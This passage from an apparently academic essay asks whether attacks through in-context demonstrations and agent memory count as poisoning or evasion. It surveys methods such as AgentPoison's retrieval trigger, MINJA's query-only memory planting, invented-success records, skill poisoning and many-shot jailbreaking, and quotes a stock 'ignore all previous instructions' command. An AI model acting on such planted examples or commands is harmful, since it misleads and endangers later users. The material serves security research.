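This argument requires only that demonstrations have the same function as training data, not the same mechanism, such as gradient descent, or the same lasting effect, such as changed weights. Much of the disagreement comes from taking evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

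The definition fits how researchers already use the term "training data". SpamBayes learns by counting words, not by gradient descent, but the mail it counts is still its training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't calculate a rule in advance. It stores its examples and, for each new input, finds the most similar ones and copies their labels. Researchers call those examples training data too, although the classifier searches them again for each query. So neither the failure to find gradient descent in language models nor the dependence of Δ*W* on the query refutes the argument.

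The definition excludes instructions, because an instruction gives the model the rule, whereas the model has to infer the rule from examples. An instruction to label every review "negative" is therefore not training data, even though it also determines how the model treats new inputs. This distinction can be less clear in real prompts, because the layout of demonstrations can work like an instruction, as it seemed to in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

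Whether models infer rules from demonstrations depends on the attack. The best evidence that they do comes from rules a model could not have known beforehand. GPT-4 learned from a prompt that an arbitrary word meant "positive", and text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels so often that its accuracy on the true labels fell well below chance. Min and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that demonstrations often just show a model which familiar task it faces. Recognizing the task is still a kind of inference from examples, and on the Bayesian account in-context learning is only that. Kim and colleagues, however, built jailbreaks from meaningless text, which contains no rule to infer.

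The claim that in-context learning works by the same mechanism as gradient descent has much less support. It holds for models with linear attention trained on regression, but is doubtful even for GPT-2-style models trained on the same problems. For language models, the best-known similarity scores were no better than those of an untrained network. The argument that demonstrations are training data is therefore weakest when it depends on the model running gradient descent on them.

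A fine-tuned model keeps the behaviour it learned even if a developer deletes the training examples, whereas a model that learned from examples in its prompt goes back to its earlier behaviour once they are removed. Being able to remove examples this way also makes a harmful one easier to trace in a prompt. As *When Thoughts Become Memory* points out, deleting part of a context and running the model again shows what that part contributed. For a fine-tuned model, the same test generally requires retraining without the example.

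"Implicit malicious fine-tuning" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model has been damaged. The next conversation starts with the original weights, however many harmful demonstrations the previous one contained. Demonstrations are training data for the inner loop, and they become training data for the outer loop only if a developer later adds the conversation to a fine-tuning dataset.

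## Stored examples and agent memory

Many applications save examples and copy them into later prompts. A harmful example can therefore keep misleading the model until someone deletes it, whereas an attack on a single prompt ends with that prompt. The saved example can also affect users who have had no contact with the attacker.

### From the store to the prompt

Suppose the restaurant chain replaces its eight fixed demonstrations with a store of 10,000 labelled reviews. When a new review arrives, a program called an encoder turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then finds the eight saved reviews with the most similar embeddings and puts them in the prompt. An attacker's example affects the answer only if four things happen:

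1. The application writes the example to the store.
2. Someone later submits a review that resembles it.
3. The software ranks it among the eight closest matches.
4. The model imitates it.

An attack can fail at writing, retrieval or use, so *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures each step separately. The software that writes to a store may also summarise or reword what it saves, so the attacker's meaning has to survive, but not the exact wording.

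Stores differ mainly in who can write to them. A developer's few-shot pool holds labelled examples that the developer wrote or collected, so an attacker has to edit the pool or add to it. The ICLPoison attack by He and colleagues targets such a pool. A retrieval database holds documents, often written by outsiders. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, Gemini rarely imitated such documents unless prompted to.

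AI agents, which are models that use tools such as databases and web browsers to carry out tasks, often keep a record of their past tasks. Each entry contains a request and the steps the agent took. When the agent gets a new request, it retrieves similar entries to use as demonstrations. The agent writes these entries itself, so an attacker may be able to add one just by giving it a task.

Agents also store facts and plain instructions. An attacker can plant a false one, such as a note that a user wants invoices sent to a certain address, but this kind of attack doesn't depend on in-context learning.

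### Why a few entries can reach many prompts

Suppose an attacker adds five complaints about slow service, all labelled "positive", to the store of 10,000 reviews. If the software chose eight examples at random for each prompt, about 4 prompts in 1,000 would contain a poisoned one (8 × 5/10,000 = 0.4%).

Now suppose the software chooses stored examples by their similarity to the new review. One new review in ten complains about slow service, and the store also holds 1,000 correctly labelled complaints about it. How many new reviews the attacker can affect depends on how similar the five entries are to each one, compared with those 1,000 complaints.

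| The five poisoned entries | Affected prompts per 1,000 | Poisoned examples in an affected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4 | Usually 1 |
| Slow service, no closer to new complaints than the genuine entries are | 4 | Usually 1 |
| Slow service, closer than every genuine entry | 100 | 5 |
| A topic found in 1 review in 1,000, closer than every genuine entry | 1 | 5 |

Choosing a common topic doesn't help the attacker by itself, because the poisoned entries must then outrank many genuine ones to be retrieved. If they do, they make up 0.05% of the store but 6.25% of all retrieved examples, which is 125 times their share of the store.

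The affected prompts also contain more poison. In the earlier formula for the sentiment prompt, with *w* = 3 and eight complaints as demonstrations, the model gives a new complaint a probability of more than 99.9% of being negative when one label is wrong, but only 50% when five are wrong.

### A trigger that controls retrieval

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, used a trigger to make an agent retrieve poisoned entries. Their attacker can add a few entries to the store, each pairing a request that contains the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. Someone must later include the trigger in a request. To find a good trigger *t*, the attacker minimises:

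−(average distance from *E*(*q* + *t*) to groups of ordinary requests) + *λ* × (average distance from *E*(*q* + *t*) to the centre of all triggered requests)

Here *E*(*q* + *t*) is the embedding of request *q* with the trigger added, and *λ* balances the two distances. The search moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones and close to one another. The poisoned entries are then the nearest neighbours of any request with the trigger, while other requests rarely retrieve them. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and make the harmful action more likely.

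Chen and colleagues poisoned 20 of 23,000 records for a driving agent, 4 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 of about 700 records for a healthcare agent. In 81.2% of tests with the trigger, the agent retrieved only poisoned examples. The paper's headline success rate of over 80% refers to this retrieval figure. The attack achieved its final goal in 62.6% of tests. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by an average of 0.74%.

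A trigger that works in a fixed prompt may fail when an agent retrieves examples from memory, because it doesn't control which examples are retrieved. In one test of the healthcare agent, BadChain's trigger filled the prompt with poisoned examples 11% of the time, compared with 99% for AgentPoison's.

The 62.6% figure may include failures that the attack didn't cause. In one test of the question-answering agent, BadChain's trigger retrieved a full set of poisoned examples 2.8% of the time, yet Chen and colleagues counted 44.4% of attempts as successful. Prompts with only some poisoned examples could explain part of this gap. Ordinary mistakes could explain the rest, but the results include no success rate for the same agents without an attack.

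### Records planted by an ordinary user

AgentPoison requires write access to the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

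The attacker asks a normal question about the victim and adds a note falsely claiming that the data has moved to another patient's record. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up the wrong patient and saves the whole exchange. The attacker then sends versions with shorter and shorter notes, and the agent fills in the missing explanation by imitating its earlier records. Eventually the store contains ordinary-looking questions paired with false reasoning. These stored examples, rather than the attacker's original instruction, mislead the next user's session.

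Dong and colleagues tested healthcare, shopping and question-answering agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim did too. Performance on unrelated questions changed by less than 2 points for the healthcare and shopping agents but fell by 10 points for the question-answering agent.

These stores were small and heavily poisoned. They started with four records or none, and the attacker could plant 10 or 15 questions among 30 or 50 from other users. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in one healthcare dataset but stayed above 80% in another and in the shopping test.

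*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop. When the store already held six legitimate records instead of being empty, MINJA's success rate fell from 62% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The attacker sent only two poisoned queries in this test, but they made up a quarter of the eight records. Unlike in the tests by Dong and colleagues, two of the six legitimate records were about the victim. In those tests, the other users' questions never mentioned the victim, so no legitimate records about that patient competed with the poisoned ones. However, Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, and their agent chose records by matching characters instead of meaning.

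### Invented successes

An attacker can also invent a past task and present it as a success. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted entries that recommended unsafe shortcuts for data analysis, such as skipping validation, and marked them as safe and validated. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, read a document containing code and ran the code, which created a store of 100 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. Across 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (47.9%) were poisoned, more than five times their share of the store.

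Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the shortcuts, but they report only what it retrieved, not what it then did. The attack also assumes that the agent will run code it finds in a document, and an attacker who can rely on that may have more direct ways to cause harm.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did measure later behaviour. The researchers put invented successes and explicit commands to remember something into material that two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, read during their tasks. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B. The last column is the product of the other two rates.

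| Agent and planted item | Agent stored it | It affected a later session, once stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, invented success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| OpenClaw, explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% |
| Hermes, invented success | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Hermes, explicit command | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |

The agents stored invented successes more readily than commands but were less likely to act on the successes later. Hermes was more vulnerable to both than OpenClaw, partly because it saves more and puts its saved memory into the system prompt of every new session, so a poisoned entry reaches the model even if it doesn't resemble the user's request. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

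Dash and colleagues also cite real-world incidents of memory poisoning involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

### Errors that copy themselves

Agents can fill their own memory with bad examples, even without an attacker. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. If the old output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake, and saving the result added another bad example to memory.

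In one experiment, a healthcare agent started with 100 records in memory and attempted nearly 2,400 tasks. It answered 16.9% of them correctly when its memory stayed fixed, 13.0% when it saved every attempt, and 38.9% when it saved only attempts that matched the known correct answers. A driving agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9% respectively. Results for a third agent, which detected network attacks, varied by only a few percentage points.

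This copying can preserve a poisoned example after someone deletes the original. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects one later task from an error that the agent also writes into a new memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often new copies appear, but they planted instructions rather than examples. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the later sessions that retrieved the planted instruction, 18% to 40% retrieved a newer copy, alone or with the original.

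Agents often did not follow the instruction after retrieving it. In four of the five systems, the agent carried it out in about 23% of the sessions that retrieved it, and in the fifth, in 14%. Existing memories also made the attack less effective, as they did for MINJA. When the store already held about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. But a low rate per task can still affect many users. In the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of test runs included at least one later task in which the agent followed the instruction.

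### From examples to rules

Besides replaying old tasks, some agents review them and write general rules for the future, so an attacker can do harm with examples that are entirely correct. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems together with methods that solved those problems but would fail on most others. Each example also included a warning that disaster would follow if the agent didn't use the method. The agents tended to turn these examples into rules and apply them far too widely.

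On mathematics questions, a GPT-4o agent's accuracy fell from 91.4% with its normal memory to 40.3% after the attack. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 98.9% to 28.6%, below the 96.0% it scored with no memory. OpenClaw's scores fell less on other tasks, from 93.1% to 69.4% on medical questions and from 100% to 96.5% on tasks that required tools, but the tool tasks took it more than twice as many steps.

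The attack resembles clean-label poisoning, since anyone who checked an example would find a correct solution. It is also a borderline case of in-context learning, because the agent infers a rule from the attacker's examples when it writes to memory, then retrieves that rule, rather than the examples, when it answers the next user.

Other agents turn their records into "skills", which are saved procedures for a type of task. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a memory as a record of what happened and a skill as a specification of how to act. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a bad example in the records corrupts a skill only if the behaviour it shows also seems useful, frequent and general. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an attack that arranges real successes so that the resulting skill keeps the behaviour but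 omits the limits on when it applies. The survey reports that behaviour planted by another attack, SkillJack, can persist in a skill after its source records are gone.

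## Poisoning or evasion?

Planting a harmful example in an agent's memory could be called poisoning, because the example can keep misleading the agent until someone deletes it, or evasion, because the model's weights never change.

### The case for evasion

1. Poisoning corrupts a model during training, while evasion gets a wrong result from a trained model by changing its input.
2. When a model reads an attacker's demonstrations, its training is over and its weights are fixed.
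3. The demonstrations are part of the input, and their effect ends with the prompt.
4. An attack through demonstrations is therefore evasion.

Classifications based on when an attack happens point to evasion. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi et al., 2025) sorts fifty attacks on language models and their infrastructure, placing poisoning in the training phases and evasion at inference. It has no entry for poisoned demonstrations, but by its rule they would count as evasion. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi et al., 2026) builds a much larger classification from 932 papers. It covers only attacks on models in use, and excludes data poisoning because poisoning requires "a fundamentally different threat model". It includes attacks on in-context learning as 8 of its 316 types of jailbreak.

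The argument fits the attacker's position well, because someone who types demonstrations into a chat needs no access to the training process and leaves the operator no damaged model to repair.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because the definition of poisoning doesn't include how long an attack lasts. Suppose a spam filter retrains from scratch every Monday, using only the previous week's mail. Poisoned mail would affect it for only a week, but the attack would still be poisoning. Demonstrations in a shared pool can also outlast any single prompt.

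The usual definition of evasion doesn't fit either. Vassilev and colleagues describe an evasion attack as modifying a test sample so that it stays similar to the original but gets a different prediction. In the advICL attack, the attacker edited only the demonstrations, not the text that the model misclassified.

### The case for poisoning

1. Poisoning corrupts examples from which a learner works out a rule for later inputs.
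2. A language model works out such a rule from its demonstrations.
3. The attacker corrupts the demonstrations.
4. The attack is therefore poisoning.

He and colleagues, who designed ICLPoison, call the attack poisoning in their title, *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*. Zhao and colleagues also treat it as poisoning in their 2025 survey of data poisoning, which lists in-context learning as a target alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. This conflicts with the survey's definition, which places poisoning in the training phase, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning happens at inference and does not change the weights.

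The survey also counts prompt injection as data poisoning, even when the injection is only a command to ignore all previous instructions. Such a command contains no examples from which the model could infer a rule. If it counts as poisoning, so does almost any malicious text, which makes the term too broad to be useful.

The second premise holds for some attacks, such as the nonsense-word trigger that GPT-4 learned, but not for jailbreaks built from meaningless text.

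ICLPoison is a less clear case of poisoning than simple label flipping. Its edits leave the labels correct and try to distort the model's hidden states, which looks more like crafting a confusing input than teaching a false rule. But ordinary poisoning can also work through distortion. Zhao and colleagues describe "feature collision", in which an attacker slightly alters a training image so that a network represents it like a chosen target image. The training image keeps its correct label, but the trained network misclassifies the target. Unlike ICLPoison, which aims only to disturb the model, feature collision teaches the network a particular false association.

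Another objection is that many-shot jailbreaking corrupts no honest dataset, because the attacker writes every demonstration. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as control over a subset of the training data, and use a different term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for attacks that remove a model's refusals through further training, such as on a public fine-tuning service. A user who fills a private prompt with harmful demonstrations does much the same thing without changing the weights. The model may learn from those demonstrations exactly as it would from a poisoned pool, but the user is getting around a restriction rather than corrupting someone else's data.

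### Learning while in use

Barreno and colleagues, who introduced the causative and exploratory categories, had already considered systems that keep learning. In their 2006 paper, they distinguished a learner with a separate training phase from an "online learner", which trains continuously. Because an online learner's predictions change over time, an attacker has a chance to shape the change. Barreno and colleagues warned that this could make causative attacks simpler and that gradual ones might be hard to detect. In their scheme, an attack on a system already in use could still be causative if it influenced what the system learned.

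They worked through an example with a simple detector of abnormal network traffic. The detector represents each event as a point and accepts any point within a fixed distance *R* of the average of the points it has accepted so far. It then retrains by recalculating the average. An attacker who wants the detector to accept an intrusion far outside this region repeatedly submits points at the edge nearest the intrusion, pulling the average towards it.

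In the simplest version, all the data comes from the attacker. With one point per retraining, the first moves the centre by *R*, the second by *R*/2, the third by *R*/3, and so on. After *T* retrainings, the total shift, measured in multiples of *R*, is:

*D* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*

Eleven points are enough to move the centre by 3*R*. An attacker in a hurry needs more of them. To shift the centre by *D* in *T* retrainings, where *D* is less than *T*, the minimum number of points is:

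*M* ≥ ((*T* − 1)/(*T* − *D*))^(*T* − 1)

For a shift of 3*R* in five retrainings, this gives 2⁴, or 16 points. If the attacker submits everything before the first retraining, the centre moves by only *R*, however many points there are. Existing legitimate data makes the attack much harder. With *N* legitimate points at the start, the attacker needs at least *N*(*e*^*D* − 1) points, or about 19,000 for *N* = 1,000 and a shift of 3*R*.

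An agent that saves its own records and later imitates them has a similar weakness. The MINJA attack also worked in steps, with each planted record making the next easier to plant. In some tests, legitimate records made the attack much less effective.

### One learner inside another

A language model differs from this detector in two ways. It goes back to its original behaviour when the prompt ends, and it contains two learning processes where the detector has one. The earlier notation, in which a learning procedure *H* turns training data *X* into a classifier *f*, can be extended to cover both:

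*f* = *H*(*X*)

*g* = *f*(*P*)

answer = *g*(*E*)

In the outer loop, training turns the data *X* into the model *f*. In the inner loop, the model reads the demonstrations *P* and responds to the query *E* according to a temporary rule *g*.

An attacker who changes *P* changes *g* but not *H* or *f*, so the attack is causative with respect to the inner loop and exploratory with respect to the outer loop. The arguments for poisoning and evasion are therefore both correct, the first about *g* and the second about *f*. They contradict each other only if the system has a single learning phase, as the older definitions assumed.

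Backdoors fit this description too. For a backdoor in the prompt, the attacker puts the trigger into *P* and later into *E*.

Some researchers already treat the inner loop as a phase of its own. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an agent trained to choose good actions from a record of its earlier actions and rewards. The record is empty at the start of a new task, and the agent learns as the record fills up. An attacker who falsifies the rewards corrupts the record and so influences later actions. As a defence, the researchers add a stage of adversarial training between pretraining and in-context learning.

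*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates "train-time poisoning" from "test-time poisoning" and puts BadChain's altered worked solutions in the second group. Alina Oprea co-wrote both this paper and the guide by Vassilev and colleagues, which places poisoning at the training stage. But the paper's "test-time poisoning" also covers malicious system instructions, which have the same problem as the bare command in the survey.

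### An experiment with both kinds of attack

Demonstrations and queries are hard to separate in a language model because both arrive as text in one stream. A tabular foundation model, which is pretrained on many tables, takes them as separate inputs. It receives labelled rows as context and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. Those labelled rows are a training set in the ordinary sense, since a conventional model could train on them.

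Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used this separation to compare a "context-time" attacker, who interferes with the labelled rows, with a "test-time" attacker, who changes only the row to classify. They tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and XGBoost, a widely used conventional method. The models had to tell malicious from harmless network traffic in two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. The results are averages of five runs, each with 2,000 labelled rows, half of them malicious, and 1,000 test rows.

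The context-time attacker had three methods:

- **Label flipping.** Relabel some malicious rows as harmless.
- **Backdoor.** Set certain measurements in some rows to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above average, and label those rows harmless. Later, put the same values into malicious test rows.
- **Selection.** Leave every row and label unchanged, but fill part of the context with genuine rows that closely resemble the opposite class.

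| | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success with 10 poisoned rows | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy with 20% label flipping | 98.9% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy with 20% selected rows | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ten rows are only 0.5% of the context. On CIC-IDS2017, the backdoor worked every time once 2% of the rows were poisoned, and both models still classified more than 99.8% of ordinary rows correctly when 20% were poisoned. Its success rate stayed above 91% whichever measurements the attacker used for the trigger. Label flipping seriously damaged only TabICL. Selection had essentially no effect, though Nassiri and colleagues caution that they tried only one way of selecting rows.

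For the test-time attack, they trained a small neural network to imitate the victim's output probabilities. They used it to find small changes to a row that would alter the prediction, then tried the changed row on the victim. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the largest gap between the attack and the noise, in percentage points, across the sizes they tested.

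| | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 38.0 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| N-BaIoT | 54.3 | 51.4 | 52.0 |

Evasion therefore worked about equally well on all three models, whether they learned from context or from conventional training. With the largest changes on CIC-IDS2017, the attack beat the noise control by only 0.6 points on TabICL, so the model was fragile and the attacker's choices added almost nothing. The test also let the attacker alter every measurement freely, so some of the successful rows may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

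In the label-flipping and backdoor tests, Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on clean rows, and the backdoor never worked on it. They treat this as a negative control, consistent with the attack working through the context. But XGBoost couldn't have learned the backdoor, because it never received the poisoned rows. The control does show that the extreme values alone don't make every classifier label a row "harmless". It doesn't show whether they have this effect on TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL, and the paper gives no success rate for those models on triggered rows when the context is clean.

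The control also doesn't show that conventional models resist backdoors. Nassiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor in the training data worked on XGBoost. Training XGBoost on the same ten poisoned rows would be a more informative comparison. If it learned the backdoor, the same rows would plant a backdoor in one model during training and in another during use, and it would be hard to justify calling the first attack poisoning and the second evasion.

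### Classification by access

The guide by Vassilev and colleagues does not require a choice between poisoning and evasion for language models, because its classification of attacks on generative systems has no evasion category. The main attacks in that classification are poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The guide classifies attacks on predictive systems, such as spam filters, separately, and the main ones are poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks.

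Poisoning still means interference with training. The other two categories differ in the attacker's access. In direct prompting, the attacker is the main user and writes to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker changes an outside resource, such as a web page or database, that the model will read.

By this rule, a user who types in hundreds of harmful demonstrations is making a direct prompting attack. Planting the same demonstrations in a retrieval database, as a stranger might, is closer to indirect prompt injection. The guide itself doesn't classify either case. Its list of direct prompting techniques includes role play, encoded requests, optimised strings and conversations that escalate gradually, but not few-shot or many-shot attacks.

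Iyer and colleagues also use access to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. They cite AgentPoison as an example of injection through a data source, although AgentPoison calls its attack poisoning. They cite MINJA as an example of injection that persists over time.

An attacker's access is easy to establish, and classifying attacks by it is useful to a security team, but this groups together attacks that work differently. A planted command and a planted set of mislabelled reviews both count as injection. The command works only if the model obeys it, while the reviews contain no instructions and work only if the model learns from them.

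### Hard cases

Four questions help to classify an attack: what the attacker alters, whether a model learns from the alteration before answering the query, how long the effect lasts, and whom it harms. The second question matters most for deciding whether the attack is poisoning or evasion. The others help to distinguish attacks that share a learning process.

| Case | What the attacker alters | Learner in between? | Duration | Main victims | Closest name |
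|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a private session with demonstrations | The user's own prompt | Yes, the inner loop | Until the conversation ends | People the answers could hurt | Circumvention through the inner loop |
| A stranger corrupts a shared example pool | Stored demonstrations | Yes, the inner loop | Until someone removes them | Other users and the operator | Poisoning |
| An attacker plants a trigger in demonstrations | The demonstrations, then the query | Yes, the inner loop | While prompts include the demonstrations | Other users and the operator | Backdoor poisoning |
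| A user adds an adversarial suffix, with no examples | The query | No | One request | People the answer could hurt | Evasion |
| An attacker plants records in an agent's memory | Saved records | Yes, if the agent learns from them | Until someone removes the records and any copies | Later users | Poisoning, or injection if the record is a command |
| An attacker supplies material for test-time training | Data that updates the weights during use | Yes, the weight update | Until the system discards the update | Anyone who uses the updated model | Poisoning, sometimes also evasion |
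| An attacker puts the same pairs into a fine-tuning dataset | Training data | Yes, the outer loop | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who uses the model | Poisoning |

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a person, that an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. Attackers usually find one by automated search. Vassilev and colleagues compare the method to evasion attacks on classifiers. The attacker may reuse the string in many requests, but each request is a separate attack and doesn't change how the model responds to the next.

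The private session and the shared pool show why the second question isn't enough. Both could contain the same harmful demonstrations, and the model could learn from them in the same way. But in the private session, the person who writes the demonstrations also wants the result, while users of the pool receive answers that someone else has corrupted.

Once a developer has fine-tuned a model on the same pairs, the attacker needs no further access. In one such attack, Chaudhari and colleagues altered the written reasoning in a training dataset but left the questions and final answers correct. Altered reasoning about organic chemistry, for example, could lead a model to recommend a particular product when someone later asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on subjects missing from the training data. The poisoned models also scored 10% to 15% better on three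 standard tests of reasoning, which would encourage developers to use the dataset.

### Training at the moment of use

Test-time training is the hardest case to classify. It updates a model's weights while the model is in use, for instance by running a few training steps on new material before answering. The argument for evasion relies on fixed weights and a short-lived effect, but here the effect can be short-lived even though the weights change.

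If the system keeps its updates, it is an online learner, and Barreno and colleagues' warning about causative attacks applies directly. If it discards them after each answer, the effect is as brief as that of a prompt, even though the weights did change. If we called this poisoning but didn't use the term for an attack on demonstrations, the distinction would depend entirely on where the model temporarily stores what it has learned, which makes no difference to someone who receives a wrong answer.

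The system may also train on the query itself. The attacker's text is then both the data the model learns from (*P*) and the input it evaluates (*E*), so the attack is both poisoning and evasion. A defender would have to find out whether the damage came from the update or from processing the text as input afterwards.

### What depends on the name

The name affects which attacks a company prepares for. If one team checks fine-tuning data for poisoning and another tests what users can type, both may miss a few-shot pool that the application fills automatically. Public benchmarks have a similar gap. Iyer and colleagues audited six and found that none tested whether text from an outside source could get a model to produce harmful content. Those that used outside text tested whether it could take over an agent's actions or extract information.

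Assumptions about the attacker can also be too narrow. Chaudhari and colleagues consider test-time poisoning less practical than train-time poisoning because the attacker has to intervene while the model is in use. This is a fair criticism of BadChain, where someone must add a trigger to the user's question. It applies less to a shared pool of examples, where an attacker can plant mislabelled ones once and doesn't have to act again.

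Different attacks also call for different defences. Nassiri and colleagues recommend checking where context data comes from and whether its labels are correct. That could protect a shared pool, but it can't stop a user who deliberately writes harmful demonstrations. A model that perfectly separated the authority of the system, the user and outside documents would resist commands hidden in a document, but it might still learn from demonstrations that the user was entitled to supply. If the attack is an adversarial suffix, the operator has no stored example to delete.

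Responsibility depends on who controlled the examples. In a private jailbreak, the user chose both the demonstrations and the harmful request, although the provider still has to decide how much resistance to build into the model. When someone corrupts a shared pool of examples, the user may have asked an ordinary question, and the operator decided who could write to the pool and whether anyone checked it. Calling this a jailbreak would lead an investigator to examine the user's message, which would contain nothing wrong.

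## Defending by training the model

A provider can't stop people from writing harmful demonstrations in their own prompts, but it can try to train the model not to imitate them. Such training might prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour from a prompt, or it might only mean that the attacker needs more examples. Tests with short prompts can't distinguish these outcomes, because the attack fails either way. Researchers have therefore used scaling laws to separate a model's initial resistance from how quickly that resistance falls as examples are added.

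### More of the usual training

Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to models at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the insult test and requests for deceptive content. The intercept rose during training, so harmful responses became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. The exponent did not fall, and the floor, *K*, did not shift significantly, so extra examples weakened the models' resistance about as quickly as before.

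A higher intercept protects a model whose context window is too short to hold the extra examples the attack then needs, and Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for some products. But under the power law with no floor, if the window becomes *g* times as long, *C* has to become *g*^*α* times as large to keep out the same attack. With an exponent of 0.5, *C* would have had to rise about 22-fold to offset the nearly 500-fold growth in context windows since GPT-3. An attacker can also lower *C* again by adding a second jailbreak to the examples. An exponent of zero, or a floor above the level at which the attack starts to work, would protect the model at any context length.

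### Training on the attack itself

Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot attacks. In the supervised version, each training prompt contained up to ten harmful exchanges, followed by a harmless reply for the model to imitate. They tested the model on prompts with up to 30 exchanges. The intercept rose again, and the exponent barely changed.

For the reinforcement learning version, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten shots. A second model, trained to predict human preferences, penalised harmful replies. The result was the same, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts.

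After supervised training, adding more examples of harmless replies to the prompt eventually stopped making a harmless reply more likely, probably because the model had already learned those replies so well that the examples had nothing to add. The training did not change how quickly the model learned from harmful examples. Anil and colleagues concluded that none of these methods gave lasting protection, though they did not rule out that a different kind of training could.

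### A lower prior, or less to learn

Under the Bayesian law, training could lower the prior probability of a harmful task or weaken the model's knowledge of how to do it. Only weakening the knowledge would limit what a long prompt can bring back. Arora and colleagues tested this on their small models, which had learned five random processes from artificial data. They fine-tuned the models on only one process, then used examples in the prompt to try to bring back the other four.

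A small amount of fine-tuning greatly lowered the priors of the unwanted processes but left the models' knowledge of them mostly intact. Larger amounts suppressed the knowledge too, though bigger models needed more training before they lost the ability to relearn the processes. Fine-tuning can therefore do more than delay relearning, at least in a toy model, but the amount required may be impractical. The largest fine-tuning dataset was five times the size of the pretraining data.

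Arora and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. DPO affected the models' knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it also damaged their knowledge of the preferred process. The Bayesian law's average fitting error rose from 0.028 after pretraining to 0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, so its estimates of what training changed are less reliable than its fit to the original models would suggest.

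Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned version. The tuned version had lower priors for unsafe answers to personality questions and for harmful responses to HarmBench requests. But with enough examples in the prompt, the estimated probability of the harmful task approached its maximum in both versions. They concluded that instruction tuning had changed the prior but not how well the model could learn the behaviour from a prompt. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to do more than change the prior.

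This conclusion depends on a law that fitted real models no better than competing laws did. The conclusion is also about the probability of particular harmful answers. That probability can rise without the model giving those answers, as happened when Kim and colleagues tested the same model.

If training does change only the prior, the formula of Bigelow and colleagues predicts how many more examples an attacker will need. For instance, if a developer squares the odds against a behaviour, raising them from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1, the attacker needs twice as many examples if every example counts equally, and four times as many if returns diminish with *d* = 0.5.

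### Training that flattened the curve

Meta reports better results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), having fine-tuned its models on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations. According to Meta, this largely neutralised attacks with as many as 256 shots and had little or no effect on how often the models refused harmless requests. Meta gives rates of unsafe replies but no slopes, so its results don't show whether the models learned more slowly from harmful examples or were just less likely to give unsafe replies to begin with.

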